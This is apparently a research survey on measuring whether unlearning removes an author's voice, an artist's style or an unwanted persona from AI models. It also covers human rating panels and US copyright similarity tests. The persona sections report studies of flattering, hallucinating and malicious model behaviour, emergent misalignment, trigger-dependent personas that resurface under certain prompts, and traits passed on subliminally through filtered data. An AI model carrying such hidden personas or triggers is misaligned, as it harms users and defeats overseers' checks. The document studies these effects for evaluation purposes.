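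Unlearning sharply reduced average similarity to the forgotten works and mostly preserved similarity to the retained ones. However, some outputs for the forgotten works were still rated "very similar" or "near-identical" on individual measures, especially character and world-building.

These results are weaker evidence about voice than the scores suggest. After fine-tuning, at least 90% of the outputs for the forgotten works were exact copies of the passages, which necessarily have the same style as the originals. The fall from 1.00 to about 0.3 may therefore mostly show that the model stopped reciting. The experiment did not test whether the model could still write a new scene in an author's manner.

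The forgotten set also included every work by some authors but only certain books by others, whose other books stayed in the retained set. The model was supposed to keep the voices of this second group, so some remaining similarity to them was not a failure.

It is also unclear how low the scores should have fallen. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that unlearning did not return the models to their original state. However, they gave the original model prompts about general scenarios and themes, and gave the fine-tuned and unlearned models questions from the training set, which mention particular characters, settings and events. Those details could raise similarity even in a model that had not been trained on the works. Their equivalence tests don't resolve this, because they compare the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on retained works. They also did not report how PSALM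 scores two passages by different Dutch authors of the period. If such pairs typically score 0.3, the unlearned model would be no closer to its targets than another writer of the time.

Translation is another difficulty because a Dutch author's habits with small words can't survive intact in English, and the translating models may have given all the authors some of the same habits. The judge might then count the translators' style as a similarity between the output and the original. The works are also historical, and a one-billion-parameter model may not behave like a much larger one.

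Scharrenberg and Sun checked the judge, GPT-5-nano, on 50 pairs of texts they had written to represent particular levels of similarity. In 237 of 250 runs, its score was within 0.2 of the intended one. This shows that GPT-5-nano applies their criteria consistently, but they didn't compare its ratings with those of copyright lawyers or literary scholars. They also used only straightforward prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what a user who searched for the forgotten works could recover.

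A stronger version would have the original, fine-tuned and unlearned models write the same new scenes, on subjects absent from the training passages. It would compare these scenes with books by the target author that none of the models had been trained on, and with books by the author's contemporaries translated by the same model.

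## Measuring whether a persona is gone

A persona is a set of traits, such as flattery, hostility or a named character's manner, that recurs across unrelated conversations, whereas an author's voice shows in the wording of a text. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of flattery that shaped many of the model's replies.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes having a persona from knowing about it. As with an author's voice, quizzing the model about the persona therefore doesn't show whether it is gone. The paper counts a persona as removed if its expected strength stays below a chosen limit for every instruction that requests it and every question whose answer could show it. This is close to the any-input claim, and testers can only sample those instructions and questions. They can give the model a questionnaire about itself, have a judge score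 its replies, or measure its internal activity.

### Personality questionnaires

A tester can ask a model to rate how well each statement in a human personality test describes it. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used the Big Five Inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a questionnaire on self-control. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) and three levels of randomness.

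They then gave 12 models tasks adapted from psychology to see whether the answers predicted behaviour. To test for flattery, they had a model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's conflicting opinion, and recorded whether it switched sides. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

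A questionnaire would be useful for testing removal if it predicted a model's own flattery, even through a link that would be odd in a human. In a more relevant second experiment, Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, then tried to work out from the scores which models had received that instruction. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong indicator of the instruction (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but giving in to users' opinions was not (0.03). An edit could likewise change how a model describes itself without changing its flattery. The study left out reasoning models, and for one large model, Qwen3 235B, 82% of all links ran in the human direction, so newer models may be more consistent.

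Answers also depend on context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gave a multiple-choice personality test to a model with and without a specially learned word in its system prompt. The model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the word, but near the top of the scale on all three with it.

### Scoring replies with a judge

The benchmark by Li and colleagues covers five personas. For each, a written card defines the persona, a desirable counterpart and the behaviours that don't count as the persona. The flattery card, for example, excludes reasonable agreement and politeness. Each model answers 50 questions under five instructions that demand the persona. Another language model rates each reply from 0 (no evidence of the persona) to 4 (a reply organised around it). It sees the card, the question and the reply, but not the name of the editing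 method. If L is the average rating, the forgetting score is 25(4 − L), so 100 means every reply got a 0.

The table gives forgetting scores for Llama 3.1 8B before and after an edit with PACE, a method that Li and colleagues introduce. For the last column, another model wrote five successive additions to each question to try to bring the persona back, and the score uses the strongest result.

| Persona | Before editing | After PACE | After PACE, strongest of five attacks |
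|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100.0 | 75.5 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100.0 | 91.5 |

The attacks used only 50 of the 250 prompts, and keeping the worst of five replies would probably lower the scores somewhat even without a clever attacker. Still, the edit had evidently not removed flattery. For the evil persona, the unedited model already scored 64.1 and an unedited Qwen model scored 83.4, so much of the final score did not come from the edit.

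The average leaves out replies that the judge can't interpret, which can produce a false pass. Gradient ascent, an older method, trains a model to make the persona's replies less probable. In a short trial, its forgetting score for impoliteness was 73.7, but the judge could assess only 19 of the 250 replies. A separate rating of reply quality, 1.1 out of 100, showed that the model's replies had broken down. Negative Preference Optimisation, the method that Scharrenberg and Sun used on Dutch literature, made the model much less able to reproduce its original rude replies. But the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5, because the model was now rude in different words.

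A model can also pass by becoming worse at following instructions, since the benchmark uses instructions to bring out each persona. When PACE removed impoliteness from Llama, the model's score on a test of instruction-following fell by 10.5 points. The benchmark does check that the model can still adopt the counterpart persona, which for impoliteness is courtesy. But chatbots are courteous by default, so a model that ignored its instructions would pass that check too. An unrelated persona, such as a pirate, would be a better control.

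Li and colleagues didn't compare their judge with human raters. They also told it to disregard factual accuracy, which is a problem for the hallucinating persona because its main trait is inventing facts. The judge can detect confident detail, but it isn't supposed to consider whether the detail is true.

Other researchers have checked their judges against people. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that their judge of harmful replies agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, read samples of their grader's highest-scoring replies and confirmed that most were genuine cases. Reading high-scoring replies helps catch false alarms, but a claim that a persona is gone depends more on the cases a judge misses, and people would have to read low-scoring replies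 to find those.

A judge may also respond to a model's tone more than to what it does. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) therefore records both ratings and decisions, such as how much money a model shares with another player. A model that sounds generous but shares nothing would get different results on the two measures.

### Persona vectors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2025 that a trait corresponds to a direction in these numbers, which they called a persona vector. The method needs only a description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The version that Li and colleagues use has five steps:

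1. Write instructions that demand the trait and matching instructions that demand its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Keep the pairs in which a judge confirms that one reply shows the trait and the other doesn't.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over all the replies in each group.
5. Subtract the second average from the first to get the vector v.

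Using the same questions in both groups reduces the influence of the subject. To measure a new reply with average activations h, the tester computes its projection,

s = (h · v)/|v|

which is how far h extends in the direction of v. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and flattering replies averaged (3, 1) and frank ones (1, 1). The vector would be (2, 0). A new reply at (2.5, 4) would have a projection of 2.5, closer to the flattering average of 3 than to the frank average of 1. The second number doesn't affect the result.

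Several studies suggest that projections track traits. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), projections rose linearly with the trait strength requested in the system prompt, though hallucination was hard to produce consistently. *PERSONA* (2026) tested steering, which adds a multiple of v to a model's activations during generation. Most questionnaire scores changed almost in proportion to the amount added, but this is weaker evidence because questionnaires predict behaviour poorly.

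Steering effects on behaviour vary widely. When Li and colleagues subtracted twice the flattery vector from Llama's activations, its flattery score fell from 100 to 57. The same procedure lowered a Gemma model's hallucination score only from 96.8 to 95.3, although projections at that layer perfectly separated prompts that demanded hallucination from prompts that demanded honesty. So a vector can be used to detect which persona a prompt requests even if it has little effect on whether the model adopts that persona, and an edit that lowers the projection may barely change the replies.

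PACE trains the weights to lower the projection on prompts that demand the persona, while keeping the direction of the remaining activations close to that for the counterpart. In a test on Gemma's flattery, training on the projection alone raised the forgetting score from 0.2 to only 18.3, while training on both raised it to 59.2. Once a developer has trained a model to lower a projection, a low value mostly shows that the training met its target, so judged replies are better evidence that the persona is gone.

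### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, makes it give malicious replies to unrelated questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on malicious behaviour.

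The most influential feature was named the "toxic persona" because it was most active on text that quoted morally dubious characters. Adding it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

Retraining on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced malicious replies to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the retraining had hidden the broad persona more thoroughly than the habit of writing insecure code that had produced it.

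The feature also revealed changes that the behavioural test missed. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the models gave no malicious replies to the 44 test questions until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

### The Assistant Axis

To measure how far a model has moved from its usual persona, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with up to 1,200 replies per role, and averaged the activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation during its default behaviour minus the average across the roles it fully adopted. A low projection onto this axis means the model is behaving less like its usual self.

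In simulated conversations, projections stayed in the normal range during coding and writing help but fell during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a specific authorial voice also lowered the projections. A tester who uses only practical questions may therefore miss the conversations where an unwanted persona is most likely to appear.

A model's position on the axis gives little information about which persona has replaced the default one. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but only the demon often gave harmful replies. The projection onto the axis in one turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies in the next (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value).

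Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also used the axis to control the models. Whenever a projection fell below a set minimum, they raised it to that minimum. This cut harmful replies to prompts that imposed a malicious persona by nearly 60% without reducing performance on their four ability tests. But like a filter, this control leaves the weights unchanged.

### Absent or only inactive

A low projection in ordinary conversations shows that a persona is inactive, but the model may still be able to adopt it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered aligned models with single features and got malicious replies up to 62% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the activation patterns behind misalignment from models that had not undergone any harmful fine-tuning.

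Failing to find a persona vector also doesn't prove that the persona is gone. In one case reported in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard method couldn't extract a trait's direction from a model, but the researchers recovered the trait by transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned version.

A more informative test computes the vector on the original model and steers the edited one with it. If flattery returns, the edited model's later layers can still turn that direction into flattering replies. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that shifting activations this way only opens paths that already exist in the weights. The tester should also steer with random vectors of the same length, since any large disturbance might change the replies. If flattery doesn't return, the edit may have removed it or merely changed which direction produces it.

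### Traits that return in other contexts

The light retraining that suppressed emergent misalignment may not have removed it completely. In a later study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Malicious replies to the usual questions almost disappeared. The rate was ten times higher when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the original training data. That rate was only 0.41%, or about ten replies in 2,400, but the model without any fine-tuning gave no malicious replies.

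Mixing the two kinds of data from the start produced a much larger contrast. With 20% insecure code, the model gave malicious replies less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Mixing prevents a trait rather than removing one, but a tester who used only the usual questions would have reached the same wrong conclusion.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a named persona by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples. When a question used the formatting that marked the 90, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. To prevent this, they repeated the training with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing, which gave the model an innocent explanation for the answers. Nine of the ten resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when tested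 without that prompt, but did so almost every time with it. Even a prompt that told the models never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. With a different training prompt, the persona returned only under very similar wording.

Testers should therefore include prompts that resemble the data the model learned the trait from. This is feasible when the developer knows which fine-tuning data was responsible. It is harder for a trait like flattery, which a model may have learned from millions of web pages with no common format.

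### Traits in unrelated data

A trait can also pass between models through data that shows no sign of it. In subliminal learning experiments published in 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes acquired the preference for cats, although it was not trained on the instruction.

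Later studies found the same effect in ordinary text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new tasks, even after keyword rules and a judge model had filtered out references to the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on paraphrases from a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often when the text was unrelated to that preference, and 18.1 points more often when the text contradicted it.

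A developer who removes a persona from one model and then trains it on filtered text generated by the original could therefore bring the persona back. Checking that text for flattery would give a false pass, because the text can carry the trait without containing any flattery. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed traits down chains of models and found that they faded only slowly after reaching the first student.

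The risk depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students built on the same model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished in the open models they tested when they trained all the weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights, and only at some sizes of that set. It also depended on the system prompt, so a tester who left out the training prompt could miss almost all of it. One student named wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the training prompt but 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, close to its 8.9% before training.

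## People as judges of similarity

An artist's style is roughly what people recognise in the artist's work, so the automated detectors described so far are substitutes for human judgment. A tester could instead show people an edited model's outputs and ask whether they see the target style. The answers will depend on how the tester asks the question, who the raters are, and what they know about the works.

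### Four ways to ask

A person can score the similarity of two works on a rating scale, for example from 1 to 10. Scales can register a faint resemblance, but one person may give a 7 where another, seeing the same degree of similarity, gives a 5. Testers can reduce this problem by showing everybody the same examples beforehand and having each person rate every kind of work in the test.

In a forced choice, the rater sees two candidates and has to pick one, such as the one closer in style to a genuine work. Strict and lenient raters both have to choose, so their different standards no longer matter. Placing the candidates left or right at random cancels out any preference for one side. Wright and Ommer (2022), in *ArtFID*, used forced choices to compare 13 programs that redraw photographs in the style of a painting. They showed only two pictures at a time because psychological research suggests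 that people judge worse when they have several alternatives. Each pairing of programs came up 80 times, with five people voting each time, for a total of 31,200 votes. A standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, then gave each program a score γ such that

probability that program i beats program j = γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)

A program with a score of 3 should win three out of four comparisons against one with a score of 1. Wright and Ommer used only the majority vote in each comparison, so a 3–2 split counted the same as a unanimous result. A forced choice also doesn't let people answer "neither", so a model can win most of its comparisons without looking much like the target.

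An odd-one-out test shows three works, such as two by the target artist and one by the model, and asks which doesn't belong. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. Raters don't need to know the artist's name or describe the style, but they may pick the model's picture because of a malformed hand or an unusual subject. In a related test, *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, by the political writer Richard Hanania, asked readers to find the genuine text among three. Of 592 people, 47% chose correctly, 38% chose an imitation by Claude and 16% chose one by ChatGPT. Regular readers did little better than others. The participants were volunteers, so this is weak evidence about readers in general.

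Testers can also show raters two works and ask whether the same artist made both. Including some pairs by one artist and others by two similar artists lets testers separate raters' ability to tell artists apart from their caution about answering "same". Suppose raters answer "same" for 60% of the first kind and 20% of the second. If they also answer "same" for 20% of pairs that combine a genuine painting with an edited model's picture, they are treating the model like a similar but different artist. The comparison would still work if a more cautious group answered "same" half as often for every kind of pair.

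### How closely raters agree

For choices between fixed answers, researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two raters agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each answer is. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If raters answer "yes" and "no" equally often and agree 80% of the time, kappa is 0.6. If 90% of each rater's answers are "no", they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero. This can easily happen after a successful erasure, when most answers should be "no", so a tester should measure agreement on a set that also includes many works in the target style.

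The usual measure of agreement on rating scales is the correlation r between two people's scores. It ignores constant differences, so two raters correlate perfectly even if one always gives two points more than the other. With a cutoff of 5, those two raters would often reach different verdicts.

Agreement between raters also limits how closely an automated metric can match one person's ratings. If each person's rating is a shared opinion plus an independent personal error, and two people's ratings correlate at r, even a perfect measure of the shared opinion would correlate with one person's ratings at only √r. When r is 0.25, for example, the limit is 0.5.

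### Automated metrics against human ratings

In *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score how well a photograph had been converted into one of 12 general styles, such as watercolour or cubism. They gave the model two good examples of the conversion before it scored each picture. They then compared its scores and three older metrics with human ratings of 878 converted photographs. The table covers the 728 in styles they had used to train or tune the model.

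| Metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| StyleJudge | 0.291 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.168 |
| Gram-matrix loss | 0.041 |
| LPIPS | −0.404 |

Gram-matrix loss compares two pictures by which features of an image-recognition network tend to occur together in each, so it mostly captures texture. Lokesh and colleagues reversed the sign of this metric and of LPIPS so that a higher score means a closer match.

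StyleJudge is better at ranking pictures within a style than the table suggests. The correlation rises to 0.368 when each style's average is subtracted from both sets of scores, though this still accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the ratings. The pooled figure is lower because StyleJudge scores some styles much lower than people do. Minimalist pictures averaged 3.3 from StyleJudge and 6.4 from people, while watercolours averaged 7.8 and 5.5. If a tester used a cutoff of 5 for every style, a model that could still produce minimalist pictures would often pass as having lost the style.

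LPIPS did worst because Lokesh and colleagues used it to measure the distance between each conversion and the original photograph, and gave higher scores to smaller distances. Pictures that had barely changed therefore scored best, while the human raters preferred strong stylisation. If larger distances score higher instead, LPIPS correlates with the ratings at 0.405, better than StyleJudge. That correlation is partly due to the choice of pictures, most of which came from sequences that change gradually from a photograph into a finished conversion, so more change usually meant more style. Erasure researchers instead measure the distance from the original model's picture, so they treat a large distance as a sign that the style has gone.

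The human ratings have weaknesses too. The three raters belonged to the project team and had no formal art training. StyleJudge's scores correlated at 0.33 with one rater's, but at only 0.12 and 0.11 with the others'. Each picture had only one rater, so the agreement between the three can't be measured. In a small pilot, two people's ratings of the same 50 pairs correlated at 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.49. If the true correlation is near 0.25, no metric could correlate with the ratings much above 0.5, and StyleJudge's 0.29 is better than it looks, but the pilot is too small to settle this. Lokesh and colleagues didn't test CSD.

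Earlier attempts at validation had similar problems. Wright and Ommer's metric, also called ArtFID, combines LPIPS with a version of FID based on a network trained on artworks. Its ranking of the style-transfer programs correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from their human votes. *Learning to Evaluate the Artness of AI-generated Images* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2023) repeated the calculation with 12 of the programs and new pictures, and got 0.71. Both correlations are based on averages over tens of thousands of pictures, so neither shows that the metric can judge a single picture.

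Chen and colleagues also asked people which of two pictures looked more like fine art. Gram-matrix loss matched their choices about 45% of the time, which is no better than guessing. ArtScore, the researchers' own metric, matched 56% to 64%. The researchers had excluded pairs that split people evenly, which may have made the task easier. A picture can also look like fine art without looking like the work of any particular artist, so these results have limited bearing on claims that a model can no longer produce an artist's style.

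### Expert and general readers

The choice of raters can change the result completely. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a blind comparison of imitations by trained writers and language models. Their 28 expert readers came from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing, and their 516 general readers had college degrees. Each reader saw a genuine passage by the imitated author alongside two imitations, chose between the imitations, and had to justify the choice in two or three sentences.

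| Readers | Model | Odds ratio | Share choosing the model | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Prompted | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Expert | Fine-tuned | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General | Prompted | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the shares because they divide the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the writer's. At a share of 74%, the two odds are about 2.8 and 0.35, so the ratio is about 8. The shares for the prompted models follow from the odds ratios in the same way.

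With the prompted models, the general readers split almost evenly, and any two of them agreed only about 55% of the time. Two experts agreed about 80% of the time, mostly in favour of the human writer. The general readers evidently missed a difference that the experts saw fairly consistently. So if general readers can't tell an edited model's imitations from a human imitator's, the model may have lost the author's voice, or the readers may be unable to recognise it.

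The readers' judgments of style also differed from their judgments of quality. General readers had no preference between the prompted models' passages and the writers' on style, but preferred the models' on quality (odds ratio 1.82). Experts chose the fine-tuned models' passages 74% of the time for style but 58% for quality. A tester who asks only which passage is better may therefore learn little about whether the model can still produce the style.

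People asked to judge style can also respond to other qualities of the text. Experts were less likely to choose a prompted imitation for style when an AI detector scored it as more likely to be machine-written, and clichés explained part of the link between detector scores and readers' preferences. An edit that made a model's prose more clichéd could therefore lower its style ratings even if the model could still imitate the author's voice.

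This study compared the models with human imitators, not with the authors themselves, so a model's win doesn't show that it could pass for the author. A tester can find out by including a second genuine passage among the candidates, which also checks whether the question measures similarity. PsyPost's *voters find ai generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes a study in which 948 British adults judged answers to questions from a debate programme's audience. Some answers came from real public figures, and others from GPT-4 Turbo, which played those figures using a short biography. People found the model's answers more authentic, but the researchers had told it to answer directly and conversationally, and people may have been rewarding that style. If so, authenticity ratings are a poor test of whether a persona resembles the real person.

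### What raters know about the works

Information that has nothing to do with how two works look can make them seem more alike. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Judging Similarity*, showed 152 people eight pairs of images and told them to judge only the works themselves. Half also read that the creator of the second image had copied from the first, and the rest read that the creator hadn't known about it. The average similarity rating was 4.61 in the first group and 4.28 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the pairs were analyzed separately, the difference was significant for only two, both of rugs, and the ratings for a pair based on *American Gothic* hardly differed.

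In a second experiment, all the participants knew that one photograph was a copy of another and that a finding of similarity could make the copier liable. They rated the similarity at 7.21 out of 10 when they read that the original had taken about two months to design and set up, and at 6.71 when they read that it had taken ten minutes. Telling people that the copy had cut sales of the original by over 60% did not change their ratings, though fewer people took part in that comparison.

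Balganesh and colleagues suggest that people who know about copying may look harder for similarities, and that people who disapprove of it may want to punish the copier. The first explanation doesn't account for the effect of effort very well, because both groups knew about the copying.

In *AI Artists on the Stand* (2025), Avery and Schuster tested whether people judge pictures differently when told that an AI made them. Their 397 participants read that a company had commissioned pictures in the style of a fictional painter, who then sued. Half read that a human designer had made the pictures, and half that an AI generator had. All participants saw the same works and read that a shared style alone doesn't make two works substantially similar. The table shows their average answers on scales from 0 to 6.

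| Statement or question | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| The works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| I would find infringement as a juror | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| How closely the works resemble each other | 3.81 | 4.10 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third wasn't. The first was about 0.4 standard deviations, and a replication in which a small business commissioned the pictures found a similar effect (2.29 and 2.92). Naming an AI seems to have changed people's verdicts more than their perception of the pictures. For a removal test, a plain question about resemblance is therefore safer than one that uses a legal term.

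These experiments suggest that raters who know the passages are a model's imitations will report too much similarity, which leads to false alarms. Telling raters that an edit has removed the style might make them report too little, although neither study tested this. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that when writers learned they had preferred AI imitations of acclaimed authors, many began to value the process and intention behind writing rather than the finished text. Such readers might well judge the same passages differently if they knew the source in advance.

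Pointing out particular similarities could also affect people's judgments. In *Is the Lay Audience Real or Fake?*, the law professors Edward Lee and Moshirnia describe an experiment on whether people find substantial similarity more often after being told what the alleged similarities are. They expect so, but their abstract gives no results. A tester who asks raters to look for swirling skies and thick paint might likewise make them more likely to find similarity.

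### Listeners, algorithms and courts

Music copyright cases offer a rare chance to compare the judgments of people and algorithms with those of courts. For *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) played the disputed passages to 51 people, most of them Chinese speakers without much musical training. Some heard the full recordings, while others heard only the melodies and read only the lyrics. They rated similarity on a five-point scale and said whether the second work infringed the first.

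People who heard the full recordings agreed with the courts 57.9% of the time. Since the courts had found no infringement in 22 of the 40 cases, answering "no" every time would have scored 55%. The listeners answered "no" too often, but their similarity ratings were more informative than their verdicts. When Yuan and colleagues converted those ratings to verdicts using the cutoff that best fitted the court decisions, agreement rose to 83%. With their own best cutoffs, an algorithm that counts matching notes in two aligned melodies reached 75%, and one based mainly on timbre and rhythm reached 68%. The 83%, 75% and 68% figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the cutoffs using the same 40 cases.

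Court rulings aren't a reliable standard for similarity either. Parties usually settle or drop the clearest disputes, so the ones that reach a decision tend to be hard. Courts also consider more than resemblance. In one case, two recordings had nearly identical drum patterns, but the judge dismissed the claim because the patterns were so common. In another, a judge held that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". More than half the notes matched, but listeners to the full recordings rated the similarity below 2 out of 5.

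Listeners can also be swayed by features that shouldn't count. Yuan and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Jamie Lund in which people judged the same two melodies differently when their tempo or orchestration changed. Similarly, a shared subject could sway people's judgments of whether two pictures have the same style.

An earlier version of the music study also included pairs of unrelated songs. Listeners judged nearly all of those correctly but did little better than chance on the disputed pairs. A tester who only checks whether raters can tell Van Gogh from Warhol could overestimate how well they can tell Van Gogh from his imitators.

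### Designing a panel for a removal test

A panel for a removal test should see works from at least four sources, with similar subjects and in random order.

| Source | What the ratings show |
|---|---|
| Genuine works by the target, not used as references | How often raters recognise the style when it is there |
| The closest human rivals or imitators | How often raters see the style when somebody else made the work |
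| The original model | Whether there was a style to remove |
| The edited model | Whether raters still see the style |

Raters shouldn't know which source a work came from or that the test concerns erasure or a lawsuit. They may still guess that a picture is AI-generated, which could affect their answers. Comparing the edited model with the original reduces this problem, since both produce AI images. The tester can also ask raters at the end which works seemed AI-generated.

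The tester should fix the threshold before anyone sees the edited model's results. In the music study, choosing the threshold afterwards raised agreement with the courts from 58% to 83%, and a developer could turn a failure into a pass the same way. The tester can set the threshold using the genuine and rival works, then apply it unchanged to the edited model.

The tester should decide how large a difference between the edited model and the rivals would matter, then show that the real difference is smaller. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small or careless panel will often find none. Suppose the limit is five percentage points, and raters attribute 20% of the rivals' works and 22% of the edited model's to the target artist. With 400 independent judgments of each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.6 to 7.6 points, so the model hasn't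 passed. With 1,600 of each, it runs from about −0.8 to 4.8, so the model passes. Judgments by the same person, or of the same picture, tend to be similar, so a real panel would need more judgments than this.

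## Legal tests of similarity

Juries in copyright trials also rate similarity, and US courts have spent about fifty years revising what they tell juries to compare. Researchers have begun to borrow from the law. For example, the PSALM evaluators for Dutch literary works follow EU copyright law. But a jury decides whether one particular work took too much protected expression from another, and a verdict on that can differ from a finding about whether a model still produces a style.

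### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

To win a copyright infringement suit in the US, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied from the work. The two works must also be substantially similar in their protected expression. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, judges substantial similarity with a two-part test, which it set out in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a case about a tattoo.

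The first part, the extrinsic test, is an objective comparison. The court sets aside whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas and stock elements, and compares what remains. In a portrait photograph, the sitter's face and pose are unprotected on their own, but copyright can protect how the photographer selects and arranges such elements. Experts may testify, and a judge can sometimes settle this part without a jury. A general resemblance isn't enough. JD Supra's *Top Gun and all that jazz* draws this conclusion from *Yonay*, a recent Ninth Circuit case in which shared facts and broad themes did not suffice.

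The second part, the intrinsic test, is for the jury, which decides without expert help whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the two works substantially similar in "total concept and feel". The plaintiff must win on both parts.

Requiring both parts of the test to be met makes false alarms rarer but false passes more common. Suppose each part recognises 80% of genuine cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others, and that their errors are independent. Together they recognise 64% of genuine cases and wrongly flag 4% of the others. That trade-off may be sensible in court, where a false alarm makes an innocent artist pay damages. It is a poor one for an illustrator who wants to know whether a model can still produce her style, because she has most reason to worry about false passes.

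The intrinsic test used to be closer to a test of style. "Total concept and feel" comes from a 1970 case about greeting cards, in which the cards' common phrases were not protected but their combination of words, artwork and layout was. The Ninth Circuit made the phrase part of the intrinsic test in 1977, when the makers of the children's programme *H.R. Pufnstuf* sued McDonald's over its character Mayor McCheese. At that time, the extrinsic test compared only the ideas behind the works, and the jury compared how each work as a whole expressed them. By 1990 the court had added the analysis of expression to the extrinsic test, and it described what was left for the jury as "virtually devoid of analysis".

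### The Miles Davis tattoo

In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik made a portrait of the trumpeter Miles Davis with his fingers at his lips in a "Shh!" gesture. Sedlik arranged the fingers to suggest a series of musical notes and chose the clothes, hair and lighting. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, used the photograph for a tattoo on a friend's arm. She traced it to make a stencil, then shaded the tattoo freehand with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

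Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found that it was not substantially similar to the photograph. They decided the same about a sketch and four social media posts. Von Drachenberg conceded that four other posts were similar because they showed the photograph itself, but the jury found that these were fair use, an exception that permits some unlicensed copying.

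Three appeal judges upheld the verdict on 2 January 2026. They declined to replace the jurors' impression with their own. Because Sedlik needed to win on both tests, they did not rule on the extrinsic one. But two of them, Kim McLane Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote that they would have found infringement if there were no intrinsic test.

Wardlaw pointed out that jurors are supposed to compare a work's "total concept" even though the Copyright Act denies protection to concepts, and that a work's feel can come from elements nobody owns. She also doubted that untrained people can see past a change of medium, such as from a photograph to a tattoo. Johnstone objected that "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings". He added that the Ninth Circuit had never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D* explains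 that this gives defendants a strong advantage, because courts also seldom rule for a plaintiff before trial.

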